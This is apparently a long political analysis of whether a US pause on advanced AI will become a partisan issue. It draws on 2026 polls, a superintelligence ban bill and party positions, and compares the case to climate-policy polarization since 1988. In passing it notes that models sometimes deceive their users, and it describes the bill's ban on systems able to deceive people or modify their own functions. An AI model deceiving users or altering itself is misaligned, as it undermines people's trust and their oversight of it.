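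The argument about China doesn't seem to change this much. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reported that in April more Republicans favored stricter rules than opposed them, even if the United States might lose its lead as a result. In a March 2025 survey by the same firm, majorities in every party preferred stricter rules at home. Republican support may have slipped in between, but the wording also changed, from American companies becoming less competitive globally to the United States losing its lead to China.

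The AI Policy Institute polled people on a ban that comes close to a pause as this debate defines it. The ban would make it illegal to build systems "more powerful than those currently in existence" until research had shown that they would be safe. Given a choice between the ban and no regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans chose the ban. But 64 percent of Democrats and 69 percent of Republicans chose mandatory guardrails over the ban. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute called partisan differences negligible and put the widest at 11 points, but the gap on choosing the ban over no regulation was 17 points.

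The sample had roughly 350 people from each party, so a gap between the parties has to reach about 8 to 10 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 17-point gap is therefore probably real, but the 8-point gap in the share who preferred a ban to guardrails might not be. The near-perfect agreement about AI smarter than humans is somewhat suspect, because people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements. Respondents only had to agree or disagree with one, and the question didn't mention any drawbacks or any law.

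These figures suggest that a pause has little enthusiastic Republican support to lose, because only 18 percent of Republicans preferred a ban to guardrails. But party conflict could turn away the much larger group, 56 percent, who would accept a ban if the alternative were no regulation. The June survey is a useful baseline because it came three months before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill and Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover. If a pollster repeated the question and Republican support for a ban over no regulation had fallen well below 56 percent, while Democratic support had held or risen, the influence of party leaders would be the most likely explanation.

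Voters are already somewhat divided by party over data centers. In Annenberg's survey, 57 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans opposed building new ones in their area. But only 28 percent of Republicans supported building them, so local campaigns against them could still win in places where both parties were strong.

### How to tell whether sorting has begun

A gap between the parties in one poll doesn't prove that voters are following their leaders. In a survey reported by Axios, 40 percent of Democrats expected AI to hurt their careers and wages, compared with 32 percent of Republicans. Some of that difference may come from people's circumstances, such as their age, since younger voters lean Democratic. Repeating the same questions over time, with separate questions about concern, rules and a pause, would help show whether voters are sorting by party on AI.

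If voters are following their party leaders on AI, the gap between the parties should open among people who follow politics closely, while those who don't stay roughly where they were. If it opens equally among people who never read the news, something else is probably causing it, such as layoffs or electricity bills. The gap should also widen soon after leaders take opposing positions, and most on the measure they are fighting about. If Trump campaigned against a pause, for example, Republicans' views should shift more on a pause than on safety testing. The clearest evidence would come from interviewing the same people twice. Republicans who had learned Trump's position since the first interview should have turned against a pause more than those who still didn't know it, and few people should have changed party over AI.

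By these standards, there are early signs of sorting but no proof. Concern among Republicans fell as their party returned to power, and MAGA supporters' confidence in federal regulation is what Barber and Pope's findings would predict. But the polls with the largest gaps asked different questions from those with the smallest, so comparing them over time doesn't show a trend. AI is also less tied to party than most subjects. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump on eight subjects. On regulating AI, 73 percent of Democrats said better and 68 percent of Republicans said worse, but 22 percent in each party expected no difference, a larger share than on any of the other seven subjects, which included the economy, health care and immigration.

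Most Republicans told AP-NORC in September 2026 that AI was developing too fast, although Trump had opposed a slowdown. They may have known his position and rejected it, in which case they might keep their view even if the parties fought over a pause. Or most of them may never have heard his position clearly, especially when Republicans like Mike Rogers and Bannon were saying something else. In that case, their view has not yet been tested the way a national campaign over a pause would test it. A pollster could start to separate these explanations by asking Republicans what they think Trump's position is before asking for their own.

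## Which US party would claim AI risk

Most Republicans in Congress seem to follow a party line on AI, even if Republican voters may not be aware of one. In June 2026, Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a news site that covers Washington, sorted members of Congress by their attitude to AI, based on their public statements and proposed bills. Mathur found enough material to classify 256 members, a little under half of Congress. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15 percent in each party took the opposite view, and the rest were mixed.

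The split is recent. In 2024, House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress". A Democrat has an obvious reason to blame Trump, but Vince Fong, a California Republican, called him the strongest voice on the subject.

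Mathur described the method as "inherently subjective", and it doesn't measure support for a pause. Members who sponsored a bill to protect state AI laws were probably counted as critical, and members who wanted faster permits for AI infrastructure were probably counted as positive. Neither position shows whether someone fears losing control of AI. The database also leaves out more than half of Congress. Members who have said little about AI may have weaker opinions about it, so the parties as a whole could be less divided than these percentages suggest.

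Mathur then emailed every member to check the labels. Staff for many Democrats in the critical group replied that the label was too simple, and about a dozen Democrats ended up in the mixed group instead. One was Dave Min of California, who had warned earlier in the year of "a revolution on our hands" if Congress didn't prepare for AI. His new statement began by praising AI's "tremendous innovation". Without those changes, about two-thirds of the party's classified members would have counted as critical, almost matching the share of Republicans who counted as positive. Only one Republican office asked for a change, from mixed to very positive.

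A party can claim AI risk only if some of its politicians want to be known for the issue, and in June many Democrats did not want to be known as critics of AI. Some may feel differently since September, when a researcher's resignation and AI companies' own calls for a slower pace made criticism more respectable.

### Which party voters trust

Voters have not settled on either party. In April, a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters put Democrats ahead 51 to 46 on which party would handle AI better (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). In September, a New York Times/Siena poll put Republicans ahead 42 to 40 (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). Both leads were within the margin of error. Fox's margin was 3 points for each party's share, but the margin for a lead is about twice that, because a voter who switches parties changes the gap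 by two. Two weeks after the Times/Siena poll, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gave Democrats a 13-point lead, which is much too large to be due to chance.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 17–20 April | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, published 15 September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac, published 29 September | 42% | 29% | 29% |

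The Democrats' share was almost the same in both September polls, but the Republicans' share differed by 13 points, possibly because one pollster pressed harder for an answer. Many Republicans seem unsure what to make of their party's record on AI. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on 15 and 16 September, 42 percent of Republicans could not say whether they approved of Trump's AI policy, compared with 10 percent of Democrats. These Republicans might pick their own party if pressed and otherwise give no opinion.

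Events may also have hurt the Republicans. Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax on 14 September, when the Times/Siena interviews must have been nearly over. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, based on interviews from the following week, described the Democrats' advantage on AI as "significant". But these polls came from different firms, so comparing them can't show how much opinion changed.

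Even a solid Democratic lead on AI in the fall of 2026 would be weak evidence of issue ownership, because Democrats were leading on nearly everything. In the Quinnipiac poll, they led on all seven issues, including immigration. Their average lead on the six issues other than AI was 11 points, so their lead on AI was only slightly larger than usual. In the Times/Siena poll, they trailed only on AI and led by 7 to 10 points on the economy, the cost of living, immigration and the deficit.

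Leads like these can appear and vanish within a year. *Voters favor Democrats on key issues but lack faith in either party* (Beaumont and Sanders, 2026) reported that the parties were about even on the cost of living in February and that Democrats led by 38 to 27 by the fall. Few registered voters thought either party could solve important problems. In Petrocik's theory, a party owns an issue only if its reputation on it outlasts a bad year for the other side, and neither party has such a reputation on AI. Sixteen percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had no opinion about which party was better on AI, compared with at most 6 percent on any other issue. So both parties still have a good chance of winning a lasting reputation on AI.

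In the Times/Siena poll, Democrats led on AI by 32 points among voters under 30, while Republicans led by 15 among those aged 45 to 64. Older people vote at higher rates, especially in primaries, so a Democratic lead on AI that depended on young voters would matter less in elections than its size suggests.

### The superintelligence ban bill

Democrats have done more than Republicans to claim a pause in particular, mainly through *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill that would permanently ban some systems and temporarily pause others. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Senate Democrats, and Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 23 September.

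The bill permanently bans superintelligence, which it defines as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, help design biological weapons or modify their own functions.

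The bill would pause all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies could then resume work, but would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department's head would decide what counted as "advanced" and could change the threshold as technology improved. Sanders and Casar compare the bill's maximum prison sentence of 20 years to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

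This is a pause in the full sense, but some of its wording is easy for opponents to attack. The best models of 2026 already match people at a broad range of tasks, and models sometimes deceive their users, so a critic could argue that the permanent ban covers products already on sale. The pause also depends heavily on who runs the new department. A president who opposed the law could appoint someone who quickly wrote weak rules and declared the pause over, while one who liked it could let the rule-writing drag on for years.

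The bill faced long odds in a Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*), but some employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, called it a radical position that was gaining traction. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, probably the best-known progressive in the House, is also promoting it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

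Calls for a pause continued after the election. On 4 November, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that a pause on advanced AI should be at the top of the Democratic agenda "on day 1", according to Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. Later that month, Axios reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared that their companies could not safely release their most powerful models. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) describes how four senators responded. Sanders called for an immediate pause, Mark Kelly wanted safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, Brian Schatz said it was indefensible to put the subject off until next year, and Chris Van Hollen said Congress had to step up. Alarm about AI had thus spread well beyond the progressives, and much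 further than the demand for a pause.

### What Democratic leaders plan to pass

Democratic leaders' plans for AI don't include a pause. According to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), Democrats intend to introduce bills that would protect households from rising electricity costs, require independent testing of advanced models, and clarify when companies are liable for harm. Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, named energy costs as one of his priorities. Zoe Lofgren, who wants to chair the House Science Committee, promised "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation".

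Other Democrats have been preparing rival plans. Hashim and Irwin reported that Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed "constant oversight" of the most advanced models by the government and independent experts. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs described a bill that would create an agency to set standards and an emergency switch for shutting models down. In June, Ted Lieu, a member of the House leadership, said that a Democratic commission on AI would have a framework ready for the party's leader, Hakeem Jeffries, by the end of the year.

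All this shows that Democrats have an appetite for regulation that Republicans mostly lack. Democrats also have other reasons to take up the subject. Brian Chen of Data & Society, a research institute, told NOTUS that AI threatens organized labor, that data centers harm the environment, and that the industry's visible support for Trump makes it an easy enemy for Democrats. Former President Barack Obama has privately urged the party to make AI a top priority, according to Basu.

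The industry's ties to Trump have become a less convenient argument, though, since the heads of several AI companies began calling for a slowdown that he opposes. A Democrat who supports a slowdown may now be agreeing with executives whom the party's voters dislike, and this has made some people on the left suspicious of the idea. *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (Wimbish and Dayen, 2026) suggested that the companies' heavy spending, rather than concern about safety, could be the real reason for talk of a slowdown. Someone who believes that will prefer to enforce existing laws against the companies, and may see a pause as a favor to them.

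Democrats also disagree about what they would give Republicans in exchange for their votes. When Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released a draft bill that would override state AI laws, the leaders of Lieu's commission said the same day that they couldn't support it. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported that the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed it too. Some Democrats share the Republican fear of falling behind China, and candidates still worry about the AI industry's campaign money.

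The Democrats' midterm victory doesn't settle these arguments. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) described the winning coalition as united against Trump but split over which issues mattered most. Party leaders could reasonably conclude that their voters wanted a check on Trump and had no particular demands about AI.

Democrats also have reason to fear how the stock market would react to a pause. Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development and partly because they doubted that the industry's spending would pay off. Wilkins (2026), in *New Democratic Congressional Majority Preparing Barrage of AI Legislation*, called the fall the largest one-day loss in the history of the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite. If the prospect of testing and liability bills contributed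 to that loss, a serious attempt at a pause could do far more damage, and opponents would blame the party for any losses in people's retirement savings.

### The Republican claim

The cause already has some well-known Republican supporters. Josh Hawley, a Missouri senator, is investigating AI's "existential risk", and Steve Bannon has called for presidential action to slow AI down. Ron DeSantis, Florida's governor, proposed limits on data centers and new consumer protections against AI in December 2025, and he opposed Trump's efforts to override state AI laws. Janssen wrote in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (2026) that the backlash to AI was creating "strange bedfellows across the nation."

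Religious and family groups could give these politicians the organized support that the pause movement lacks. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, campaigned against the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws, largely because it threatened child-protection laws. In May 2025, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez warned in an open letter to Trump against building smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control. Their letter is closer to the case for a pause than most of what elected Democrats have said. But family groups have mostly worked on chatbots, pornography and children's safety, and a law on those subjects could satisfy them without limiting how capable AI becomes.

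A Republican campaign on AI safety could appeal to the party's voters. *Trump and AI* reports that 73 percent of Republicans said safety was their top priority for AI, while 18 percent said innovation. Asked which of the two Trump put first, 42 percent said innovation and 28 percent said safety. Although 77 percent of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job, only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI. Most of the other 60 percent were undecided, so a Republican candidate might be able to campaign on AI safety without offending many of Trump's supporters.

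These figures are also relevant to whether Republican voters have heard Trump's position and rejected it. At least four in ten seem to know roughly where he stands, while nearly six in ten either don't know or have it wrong. A poll can't show whether the larger group would follow him if they learned more, but there are enough of them that a long public fight over a pause could change Republican opinion a great deal.

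Trump's own position has shifted several times. In June, he signed an order adding some oversight of AI companies and talked about the government taking shares in them. On 13 September, he blamed safety warnings on "negative forces", and he made the hoax remark a day later. At the United Nations on 22 September, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever won superintelligence would win overall. By early October, the White House had announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

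His tone was softer in November. Reuters, in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. Neither remark brings him close to supporting a pause, but they show that he is willing to talk about the danger after dismissing it two months earlier. A deal with Xi Jinping that he could present as his own achievement would probably attract him more than any bill from Congress.

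Other Republican leaders have taken positions that make it hard for them to support a halt. House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium in September and said the companies could slow down without Congress, though he also wanted a safety summit with them. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told Roll Call that he opposed "any form of preventing innovation in America". Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". That would let companies keep building stronger models as long as they could turn them off.

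The Republicans most open to a slowdown are mostly out of power or soon will be. Mike Rogers, who called for one during his Senate campaign in Michigan, lost to Abdul El-Sayed. DeSantis leaves office in January because of term limits, Thomas Massie is leaving the House, and Bannon has never held elected office. Hawley will be the most prominent Republican critic of AI in the next Congress, but he will be in the minority.

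### Owning AI without owning a pause

When pollsters ask which party is better on "artificial intelligence", some people think about their electricity bills, some about their jobs and some about losing control of the technology. A party could earn a lasting reputation as the better one on AI through its positions on electricity bills and jobs, without supporting a pause.

Democrats are closest to owning data centers as an issue. Schumer has made the centers' energy costs a priority, and Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, is planning one large bill on their electricity, water use and secrecy. Cappelletti cited a poll in which 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier, with Democrats driving much of the increase. But as with the local ballot measures, a company could resolve these complaints and still train a more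 dangerous model.

Worry about jobs may not lead to demands for a pause either. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona has proposed a public employment program for people who lose work to AI, which would help them cope while companies kept improving the technology. A party that promised to share out AI's profits, as Sanders would with his proposed public fund, might even come to depend on those profits. A government that owned half of OpenAI, for example, would lose money by pausing the company's work.

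A party that made AI regulation its issue would help a pause more directly. A government can't enforce a limit on capability until it can measure capability, and the testing agencies that Cantwell, Trahan and Beyer have in mind would learn how to do that. Hearings could help too, because company staff who fear their own models could say so under oath. But once a party has passed a testing law, its leaders may tell voters they have dealt with AI. Many voters would probably believe them, since polls show that far more people want safety rules than want development to stop.

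A pause is currently a position of the Democratic Party's progressive wing. Republicans can therefore call it a left-wing idea, even though it has too little support among Democrats for their leaders to schedule a vote. Pause advocates who hope for one party's backing could face the other party's hostility before they get any help.

A pollster could find out whether this is happening by asking about specific AI issues instead of AI in general. The poll could ask separately which party people trust more to keep electricity bills down near data centers, to help workers who lose jobs to AI, and to decide whether companies must stop building more powerful systems. If most people had no answer to the last question, neither party would have claimed the pause yet, even if one led on the other issues.

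### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

Pending bills die when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. The cosponsors will show whether support has grown beyond progressives. Adding twenty more members of Casar's caucus would change little, but adding a committee chair, a Democrat from a swing district or a single Republican would be an advance.

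The framework that Lieu promised Jeffries will probably be better evidence of where the party as a whole stands. Its most important detail is whether it restricts the development of AI or only its deployment, a distinction that Mills also thought worth watching among lawmakers. If it let an agency refuse permission to train a model, Democrats would have accepted most of the substance of a pause, even if none of them used the word. A framework limited to testing before release would not advance demands for a pause.

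Votes will be more informative than speeches, particularly votes on a compromise that combined mandatory testing with limits on state laws. If many members of both parties voted for it, each party could claim some credit for AI safety, and neither could easily claim the issue as its own. Ed Mills, who runs policy research at the investment firm Raymond James, has raised the possibility that Democrats might instead attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year, such as the one that funds the military. Trump would then have to accept the rules or veto a bill he needs.

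Republican voters may learn what their party thinks from Trump's response to the first serious Democratic bill more than from anything else. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expected stiff opposition from the Trump administration. A veto and the weeks of argument around it would probably make Trump's position known to many of the Republicans who don't yet know it. If he signed a testing law, it would be easier for a Republican to propose going further.

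The presidential primaries begin in early 2028, but candidates will take positions well before then. AP's *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026) reported that possible Democratic contenders were already competing over AI last fall. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, published a plan to regulate AI in September, and Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up California's system of independent oversight. Moore has since said that voters hate AI because they fear losing control. Likely candidates avoided questions about Sanders's pause earlier in the year, so an endorsement from one of them would be significant, and more so if the others felt they had to follow. Sanders is 85. If he doesn't run, another candidate, most obviously Ocasio-Cortez, may adopt the pause to win over his supporters.

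The Republican primaries could matter just as much. JD Vance would find it hard to break with Trump's record on AI, which gives a rival a reason to do so. Iowa would be a natural place to start if it keeps its early contest, because religious conservatives make up a large share of Republican caucus-goers there. A candidate who promised to stop the AI companies and did well in Iowa would make it much harder for the party to unite against a pause. If no Republican ran on that promise and the Democratic nominee supported a pause, most voters would first encounter the issue in the general election, as a choice between the parties.

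## What polarization did to climate policy after 1988

In 1988, when many Americans first heard about global warming, the subject did not divide the parties, even though it was a presidential election year. On 23 June, James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told a Senate committee he was 99 percent confident that natural variation could not explain the planet's warming. In August, George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to meet the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1990, he signed a law that capped power plants' emissions of sulfur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, and let companies trade permits to emit it. The Senate had passed the bill 89 to 10.

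Twenty years later, Democrats tried to use the same method, cap and trade, on carbon dioxide, and not one Republican senator would support them. People who want to keep AI risk out of party conflict often point to this history. It helps their case only if Democratic support helped drive Republicans away and a climate law could have passed if Republicans had stayed.

### Twenty-two years of bills

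The first serious attempt to put a price on carbon failed because of Democrats. In 1993, Bill Clinton proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels as part of his budget. The House passed it by 219 to 213 with no Republican votes. In the Senate, Democrats from energy-producing states, most prominently David Boren of Oklahoma, refused to accept it, and a small increase in the gasoline tax replaced it. Because the budget was going through reconciliation, Clinton could have passed the energy tax without Republican votes if his own party had supported it.

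Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994. Their leaders then began to attack climate science as well as climate policy, according to *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (McCright and Dunlap, 2011). George W. Bush promised in his 2000 campaign to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, then dropped the promise two months after taking office.

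Some Republicans continued to support limits on carbon emissions. Senator John McCain of Arizona and Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote a cap-and-trade bill that got 43 votes in 2003, with six Republicans voting for it and ten Democrats against. A second version got 38 votes in 2005. In 2008, McCain and Barack Obama both ran for president promising cap and trade. The Republican platform that year was vaguer about the science than McCain was, but it called for "measured and reasonable steps" to reduce the effect of carbon emissions. The party's 2012 platform opposed cap and trade altogether.

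The best chance to pass a climate law came between those two platforms. In June 2009, the House passed the Waxman-Markey bill, written by two Democrats, by 219 to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it. That summer, protesters from the Tea Party, a new conservative movement, shouted down Democratic members at meetings in their districts. Senators spent a year looking for a version that could get 60 votes. In July 2010, Harry Reid, the Democratic majority leader, gave up without holding a vote.

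### Congress split before voters did

Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, tracked how the parties in Congress voted on environmental issues, using scores from the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group. Each year the league picks important environmental votes and scores every legislator from 0 to 100 on how often they voted its way. Gallup has the longest series on voters' views about climate specifically, having asked since 1997 whether the effects of global warming have already begun. Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, broke the answers down by party.

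| Year | Gap between the parties' scores in Congress (Skocpol) | Gap between Democratic and Republican voters on whether warming has begun (Dunlap and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 24 points | |
| 1980 | 13.5 | |
| 1990 | 29 | |
| 1997 | | 4 points |
| 2000 (Congress), 2001 (voters) | 63.5 | 12 |
| 2008 | | 34 |
| 2010 | 73.5 | 41 |

The scores overstate how many politicians changed their minds. Some of the gap opened because voters in the South replaced conservative Democrats with Republicans. The league also added more climate votes to its list over the years, and party leaders choose which bills reach the floor. But the gap more than doubled in ten years, which is too much for those explanations alone. It is also fairly clear that Congress split before voters did. By the end of the 1990s, Congress was already divided over the environment, while Republican and Democratic voters still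 gave Gallup similar answers about warming.

Voters had started to divide over environmental spending earlier, though much less. The Society Pages, a sociology website, describes a 2014 study by Aaron McCright, Chenyang Xiao and Riley Dunlap of responses to the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey. From 1974 to 2012, Democrats were always more likely to say the government was spending too little on environmental protection. The gap held steady until 1990 and then grew substantially.

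Democrats and Republicans moved apart on climate while the national average barely changed. In 1997, 48 percent of Americans told Gallup that warming had begun, and in 2010, 50 percent did. Over the same years, the share rose from 52 to 70 percent among Democrats and fell from 48 to 29 percent among Republicans.

Education widened the split. McCright and Dunlap pooled Gallup's surveys from 2001 to 2010 and found that 79 percent of Democrats with a college degree thought warming had begun, compared with 59 percent of those without one. Among Republicans, a degree raised the figure only from 40 to 45 percent. Republicans who said they understood the subject very well were less likely than other Republicans to think warming had begun. Zaller's model predicts this pattern when leaders disagree.

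### Why Republicans turned

One explanation for the polarization is that, once governments began to discuss limits on emissions, coal and oil companies and conservative foundations paid for a long campaign to cast doubt on the science. Skocpol cites a count of 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that disputed environmental problems. Conservative think tanks had sponsored 130 of them or had ties to their authors. Publication rose sharply in the 1990s, as Republicans' environmental voting scores in Congress fell. Skocpol treats the books as evidence of a larger effort and doesn't claim that they changed anyone's vote.

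That effort reached ordinary Republicans through television. Public worry about warming was rising in 2006 and early 2007, partly because of *An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary featuring former Democratic vice president Al Gore. According to research by Frederick Mayer that Skocpol cites, Fox News switched in February 2007 from reporting climate science to calling it a hoax. The channel ran 39 climate stories in 2006 and 190 in 2007. Skocpol thinks this was when conservative voters learned to dismiss climate change, well before Obama took office.

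Gallup's figures on whether warming has begun fit a later date better. Republican agreement slipped from 46 percent in March 2007 to 42 percent in March 2008, a change small enough to be chance. It then fell to 32 percent in 2009 and 29 percent in 2010, when Obama was president and a climate bill was moving through Congress. Democratic agreement also fell by 8 points from 2008 to 2009, so the recession probably explains part of the drop. On other questions, such as whether the news exaggerates warming, Republicans did become more skeptical in 2007.

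Another explanation is that Republicans turned against regulation in general, including climate policy. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found similar party patterns in people's concern about other environmental problems. A campaign about climate science would not obviously produce those patterns. Antonio and Brulle (2011), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, also treated the climate split as part of a broader polarization. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* goes further, arguing that by the time of that fight a radicalized conservative movement had more influence over Republicans than business did.

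These two explanations overlap, because many of the same donors paid for the attacks on both climate science and regulation, but they have different implications for other movements. If the fossil fuel industry was the main cause, a movement that faces friendlier companies might avoid what happened to climate policy. If the main cause was a dislike of federal power, any demand for a strict federal limit is in danger, whoever funds the opposition.

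Some experimental evidence supports the second possibility. In 2014, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay gave people the same scientific statement about rising temperatures but paired it with different remedies. About 55 percent of Republicans accepted the statement when the remedy relied on the free market, compared with 22 percent when it relied on regulation. People seem more likely to doubt a problem when they dislike the proposed solution. A pause is a harsher remedy than a carbon tax, so proposing one may lead some Republicans to doubt the danger of AI as well as the pause itself.

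### The case that Democrats caused the backlash

One explanation for Republicans' turn away from climate policy is that Democratic leaders drove them away by taking up the cause. This explanation matters most for deciding whether to align with one party or stay out of party conflict. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula's *Party Cues in the News* (2020) gives the best evidence for it. Most researchers who study party cues ask whether people follow their own leaders. Merkley and Stecula asked whether people also move away from the other party's leaders when they learn where those leaders stand.

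One study combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a single measure of climate skepticism, calculated quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and annually from 1986 to 2014. The researchers used a computer program to analyze news coverage over the same periods and measure possible influences on skepticism, including statements by politicians of each party. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans. The researchers also ran an experiment in which they controlled which party cues 3,000 Americans saw, and they concluded that cues from the opposing party had played an important part.

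A backlash of this kind is plausible because Republican voters would have known what Democrats such as Al Gore thought about the climate even if they had never heard a Republican senator discuss it. In an earlier study of news stories, Merkley and Stecula found that Democratic politicians appeared in climate coverage more often than Republicans and with a more consistent message.

The polls and news coverage can't settle this, though, because Democrats talk most about climate when they have a bill to pass, which is also when industry spends most to defeat it. In early 2007, Gore's film was winning prizes in the same month that Fox changed its coverage. If Republican skepticism then rose, either could have caused it, or people could have been reacting to what they heard about Gore on Fox. The experiment avoids this problem, but it recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website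 where people do small tasks for pay, so they are not a random sample of Americans.

Other research points partly the other way. Robert Brulle, Jason Carmichael and Craig Jenkins built a quarterly index of public concern about climate from 2002 to 2010. According to Skocpol, they found that statements by Democrats raised concern, while Republican votes and arguments against environmental bills lowered it. Both results could be right if Democrats alarmed their own supporters and irritated the other side, but they imply different net effects on the country. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, traced conservatives' doubts to what political leaders said. News exposure was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution, which politicians rarely discuss. This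 is strong evidence that political leaders in general influence public doubts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of Democrats.

Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed people before and after the Clinton administration's campaign for action on warming in the fall of 1997, ahead of the Kyoto climate conference. National opinion hardly moved, but strong Democrats shifted toward Clinton's view and strong Republicans shifted away from it. Over a longer period, the sociologist Erik Johnson studied the answers of more than 20,000 people and found that support for environmental spending fell under Democratic presidents, mainly among Republicans. Johnson's explanation, as Sorensen reports in *Public support for environmental spending hinges on White House*, is that a Democratic president mobilizes Republican opposition. Support recovered under Ronald Reagan, although he had campaigned on weakening pollution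 laws.

Johnson's finding suggests that waiting for a Democratic president could reduce Republican support for a pause even if Democrats say nothing about AI before then, because some Republicans who now want more regulation may want less once a Democrat would be in charge. Democratic leaders therefore probably did some of the damage on climate. But Republican politicians had moved a long way before most Republican voters did, and they were answering to donors and activists who would have objected to carbon limits whoever proposed them.

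### Whether a climate law would have failed anyway

In 2009 and 2010, Republicans had a reason unrelated to climate for refusing any deal. Their leaders in Congress had decided to oppose whatever Obama proposed, hoping to gain from his failure. Environmental groups had presented cap and trade as a nonpartisan idea for years, but that did not change the Republicans' calculation. The groups' main coalition, the US Climate Action Partnership, included the heads of large companies and published a detailed plan in January 2009. It brought almost no Republican votes.

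The Republicans who might have voted for the bill also had to win primaries. McCain faced a challenger from the right in 2010 and abandoned the policy he had sponsored. Mike Castle of Delaware, one of the eight Republicans who had voted for Waxman-Markey, lost his Senate primary that year to a Tea Party candidate. According to Skocpol, 19 of the 20 serious Republican challengers for the Senate said climate science was inconclusive or wrong. By then, supporting climate policy could end a Republican's career, though most voters still ranked climate far below the economy.

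Democrats alone could not have passed the climate bill either. They and their independent allies held 59 Senate seats when Reid gave up on it. If ten of them had voted no, as ten Democrats did in 2003, supporters would have needed 11 Republicans to reach 60 votes. Even the six Republicans who backed McCain's first bill would have left them five short. A bill that raised the price of coal and oil was bound to lose some Democrats from states that produced or burned a lot of them, so polarization after 2003 can't explain the defeat by itself.

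Mildenberger's *Carbon Captured* offers a theory, *double representation*, of why this happens in many countries. Carbon polluters have allies on the right, in business associations that object to the cost, and on the left, in industrial unions that fear for jobs. Polluters are therefore represented in the governing coalition whichever side is in power. Climate policy also splits businesses, since a carbon price hurts a steelmaker much more than a software company. The resulting coalitions for climate action are too weak and scattered to build momentum, according to *Labor, Business, and the Political Barriers to Climate Action*, a 2021 summary of the argument in Chicago Policy Review. The 1993 energy tax fits this theory well, since it failed under unified Democratic government when voters were barely divided.

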